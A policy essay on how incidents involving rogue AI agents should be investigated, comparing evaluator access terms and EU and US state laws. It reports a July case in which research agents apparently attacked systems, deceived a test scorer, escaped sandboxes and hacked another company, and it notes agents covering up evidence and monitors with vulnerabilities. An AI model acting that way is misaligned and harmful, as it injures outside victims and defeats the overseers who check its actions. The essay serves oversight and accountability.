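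Apollo Research has different limits. According to its statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it separately, though it may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential this right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. The rule on what employees say protects against rumours, but it would also hold back a whistleblower's account of a decision that nobody wrote down, and an investigation of staff conduct often depends on such accounts.

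### What investigators need to see

On July 28, the day before its staff arrived at OpenAI, METR described the access it wanted. The table compares those requests with the access its team had that summer and the access OpenAI has since offered to METR and Apollo Research.

| METR's request in July | Inquiry of July and August | OpenAI's pilots from November |
|---|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only | METR may sample saved versions from one training run |
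| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, some with gaps | METR gets training and test transcripts from that run |
| Interview staff | Staff answered questions | Apollo may talk to researchers, with limits on publication |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the terms | Apollo gets selected training data |
| Retrain without part of the data, for the most thorough inquiries | Outside the terms | Not announced |

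According to The Decoder, METR also wanted companies to log misbehaviour systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. METR expected more than one inquiry because its May 2026 survey of four developers had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

By October, METR was asking for more than access to models and data. Under the approach to transparency it published that month, it may disclose whether a company has redacted its work and whether any finding depends significantly on the missing material. It also argued on October 6 that developers should treat the tools for observing their AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence. Later that month, according to METR, one of its employees and one of Redwood's reported finding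 several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. Incident investigators need to run similar tests themselves before they rely on a monitor's lack of alerts.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for broad access. Outside testers have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the July attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the embedded work. The timing still supports it, since no test of a finished product could have covered a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

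Access to the model alone would also not be enough. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that an evaluator who tests a model without its harness may miss what the complete agent can do, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, according to a summary in EconoTimes. For an incident, investigators would need both the weights and the exact harness in use at the time, preferably on machines the developer doesn't control.

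### What the law requires

Voluntary access can end whenever the developer chooses, so the remaining question is what the law can demand.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider of such a system, and the organisation using it, to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider then carries out the investigation itself.

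Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before conducting any investigation that alters the AI system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The provider doesn't have to wait for permission. The wording covers investigations, not emergency measures, so a company could still cut off a dangerous agent at once. But it would have to notify the authorities before, say, retraining the only copy to see whether the misconduct stopped.

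The Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. A reform package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves the main requirements to December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These dates don't affect the July case, because a developer's internal hacking test isn't among the Act's high-risk uses.

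Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and requires signatories to keep their incident records for at least five years. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. It can now demand documents, require access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a provider that refuses.

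These powers would give an investigator much of what METR lacked, but the Commission doesn't have to use them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack, but that EU law doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release, so it may not cover the research model from July.

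California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
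- developers lose control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to GovAI, California officials said the July attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The first and third categories require physical harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth comes closest because the agents tried to deceive the test's scorer and escaped their sandboxes, but someone would have to show that this increased catastrophic risk. A threshold like this can exclude incidents that investigators could learn from before people die.

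SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to keep unredacted copies of what they publish for five years. It doesn't require them to preserve an agent's transcripts or a suspect model after an incident, and it doesn't require an outside investigation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, says that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The deadline is much shorter than California's, but it only speeds up reporting, and the developer still investigates the incident.

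Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026. The audits start in 2028. Auditors could check whether a developer follows its own rules for keeping evidence. But they may arrive months after an incident, and a general compliance audit doesn't have to establish why one group of agents attacked a company.

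| Law | Records | Incident reports | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs for at least six months | 2 to 15 days | Not required |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Incident records, for five years under the code | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The Commission may appoint experts |
| California SB 53 | Unredacted copies of published safety documents for five years | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Not required |
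| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Published safety framework | 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Published safety framework | Required | Annual audits from 2028, not tied to incidents |

### Proposals for mandatory investigation

GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would also extend reporting to near misses in general and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In the July case, OpenAI found on July 5 that agents had fully compromised its internal software service, but as far as anyone knew then, no outside company had been harmed. Under a near-miss rule with New York's 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the compromise by July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Even if a regulator hadn't acted in time, someone at OpenAI would have had to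 write down what the agents had been doing on that service, and the leaders who didn't know about the message board might have learned of it.

*Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, an online commentary, argues that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because the company's agents happened to hack another company. The claim is slightly too strong, since outside researchers found other activity by OpenAI's agents in public records. But it is probably right about failures that stay within a company's own network, where no victim or website keeps a separate record.

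Three more of GovAI's recommendations would help investigators directly. Laws should specify what data developers must preserve, require more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action, and make developers plan repairs that someone then checks. The first is the most urgent, because even an investigator with strong legal powers can't recover a server that responders have wiped. Developers should have to keep the specified data, and copies of the affected machines, from the moment they suspect an incident until investigators release this material.

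In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a Brennan Center for Justice brief, Toh (2026) argues that Congress should examine systemic failures as a basis for regulation. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, so they could ask the questions about staff decisions that fell outside METR's terms. But they have few technical specialists, and their members have political interests. A committee could do more by obtaining documents and testimony than by analysing a thousand transcripts.

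In May, two months before the attack, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* called on Congress to make third-party evaluation mandatory. Mandatory evaluation would give outsiders regular access, but it wouldn't by itself determine who leads the investigation after an incident or what investigators can demand.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that even a good law for large developers would miss many cases. The RAISE Act defines the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them, but an agent's danger also depends on its autonomy, its tools and where it is deployed. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what happens on other people's machines, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain. They add that there are no agreed standards for incident reports or for analysis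 afterwards. Without them, two investigators could describe the same incident so differently that regulators couldn't compare it with others. Matias and Zhang also call for strong rules on conflicts of interest.

These proposals leave open who should investigate. The developer has to contain the incident and save the evidence, because nobody else can do it quickly enough. It could also investigate a near miss, provided an outsider checks the result. Once an agent has attacked another organisation, the developer shouldn't lead the investigation. A public body with power to compel evidence should set the scope and hire technical specialists. The victim should be able to submit its own logs and challenge the findings, much as opposing parties do in American air accident investigations. Congress should create this body by statute so that officials can't dismiss it midway through an inquiry, as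 they did with the Cyber Safety Review Board.

Embedded evaluators could supply much of the expertise. But if they had approved the developer's safeguards before the incident, someone else should examine those safeguards, because the evaluators would be judging their own work. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A developer has an interest in how its examiners work, so governments should treat the proposal as one party's submission.

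### Objections and replies

Developers have good reason to keep transcripts and training records secret, since these can reveal how a company makes its models and greatly help a rival. But investigators don't have to publish everything they read. METR (2026) sorts its confidential information into six levels and restricts knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. Settling who decides what counts as secret is harder, because a company that decides alone can hide embarrassing facts along with valuable ones. An outside official who reads the full version could rule on disputed redactions, and the published report could mark each one and describe its effect on the conclusions. OpenAI already sends Transluce's unredacted findings to a committee of its parent foundation's board, though a regulator would be more independent of the company.

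Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk, because each one is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credits, then probed its public systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but described both events as near misses. This risk is a good reason to bring investigators to the data, as both companies now do by providing workspace and equipment on site, but a weak reason to keep them out. Evidence isn't necessarily safer with the developer, since OpenAI's own agents took over parts of its infrastructure from within in July.

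When investigators work on site using the developer's laptops, the developer could see what they search for. A regulator could solve this by supplying the laptops itself and keeping them in a locked room on the developer's premises.

Thorough investigations are also expensive, and a full one would take much longer than the six days METR's team had on site. Developers would have to assign staff to answer questions and might have to delay a release. These costs are a reason to reserve full investigations for serious cases and to publish basic facts early. But they are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. If developers paid through a general levy, investigators wouldn't depend on fees from the company they were examining. Smaller companies that run agents would need a cheaper route, which is why Matias and Zhang propose shared infrastructure to lower the cost of reporting.

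The most serious objection to compulsory powers is that they could make companies less open. Wijk and colleagues worried about this even for investigations without legal powers. A developer that expects fines and lawsuits may search its logs less carefully, write less down, or route every discussion through lawyers. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting.

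GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. The protection has to be narrow enough that companies can't use it to escape responsibility. It could reduce fines for promptly reported incidents, but shouldn't cover destroyed evidence, false statements or victims' claims for damages. Safe harbours also don't address companies that avoid learning about incidents. Legislators could deal with that by requiring developers to search their records at set intervals and document each search, so that investigators could later see what the developer had looked for.

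When disclosure is voluntary, a company that reports an incident attracts bad publicity, while one that stays silent, as Google did about Gemini's intrusions until a newspaper asked, may avoid it. If every developer had to report, honest companies would be at less of a disadvantage. Compulsory powers are therefore justified in serious cases, even though they reduce voluntary cooperation somewhat, provided that companies can still report smaller problems without expecting punishment.
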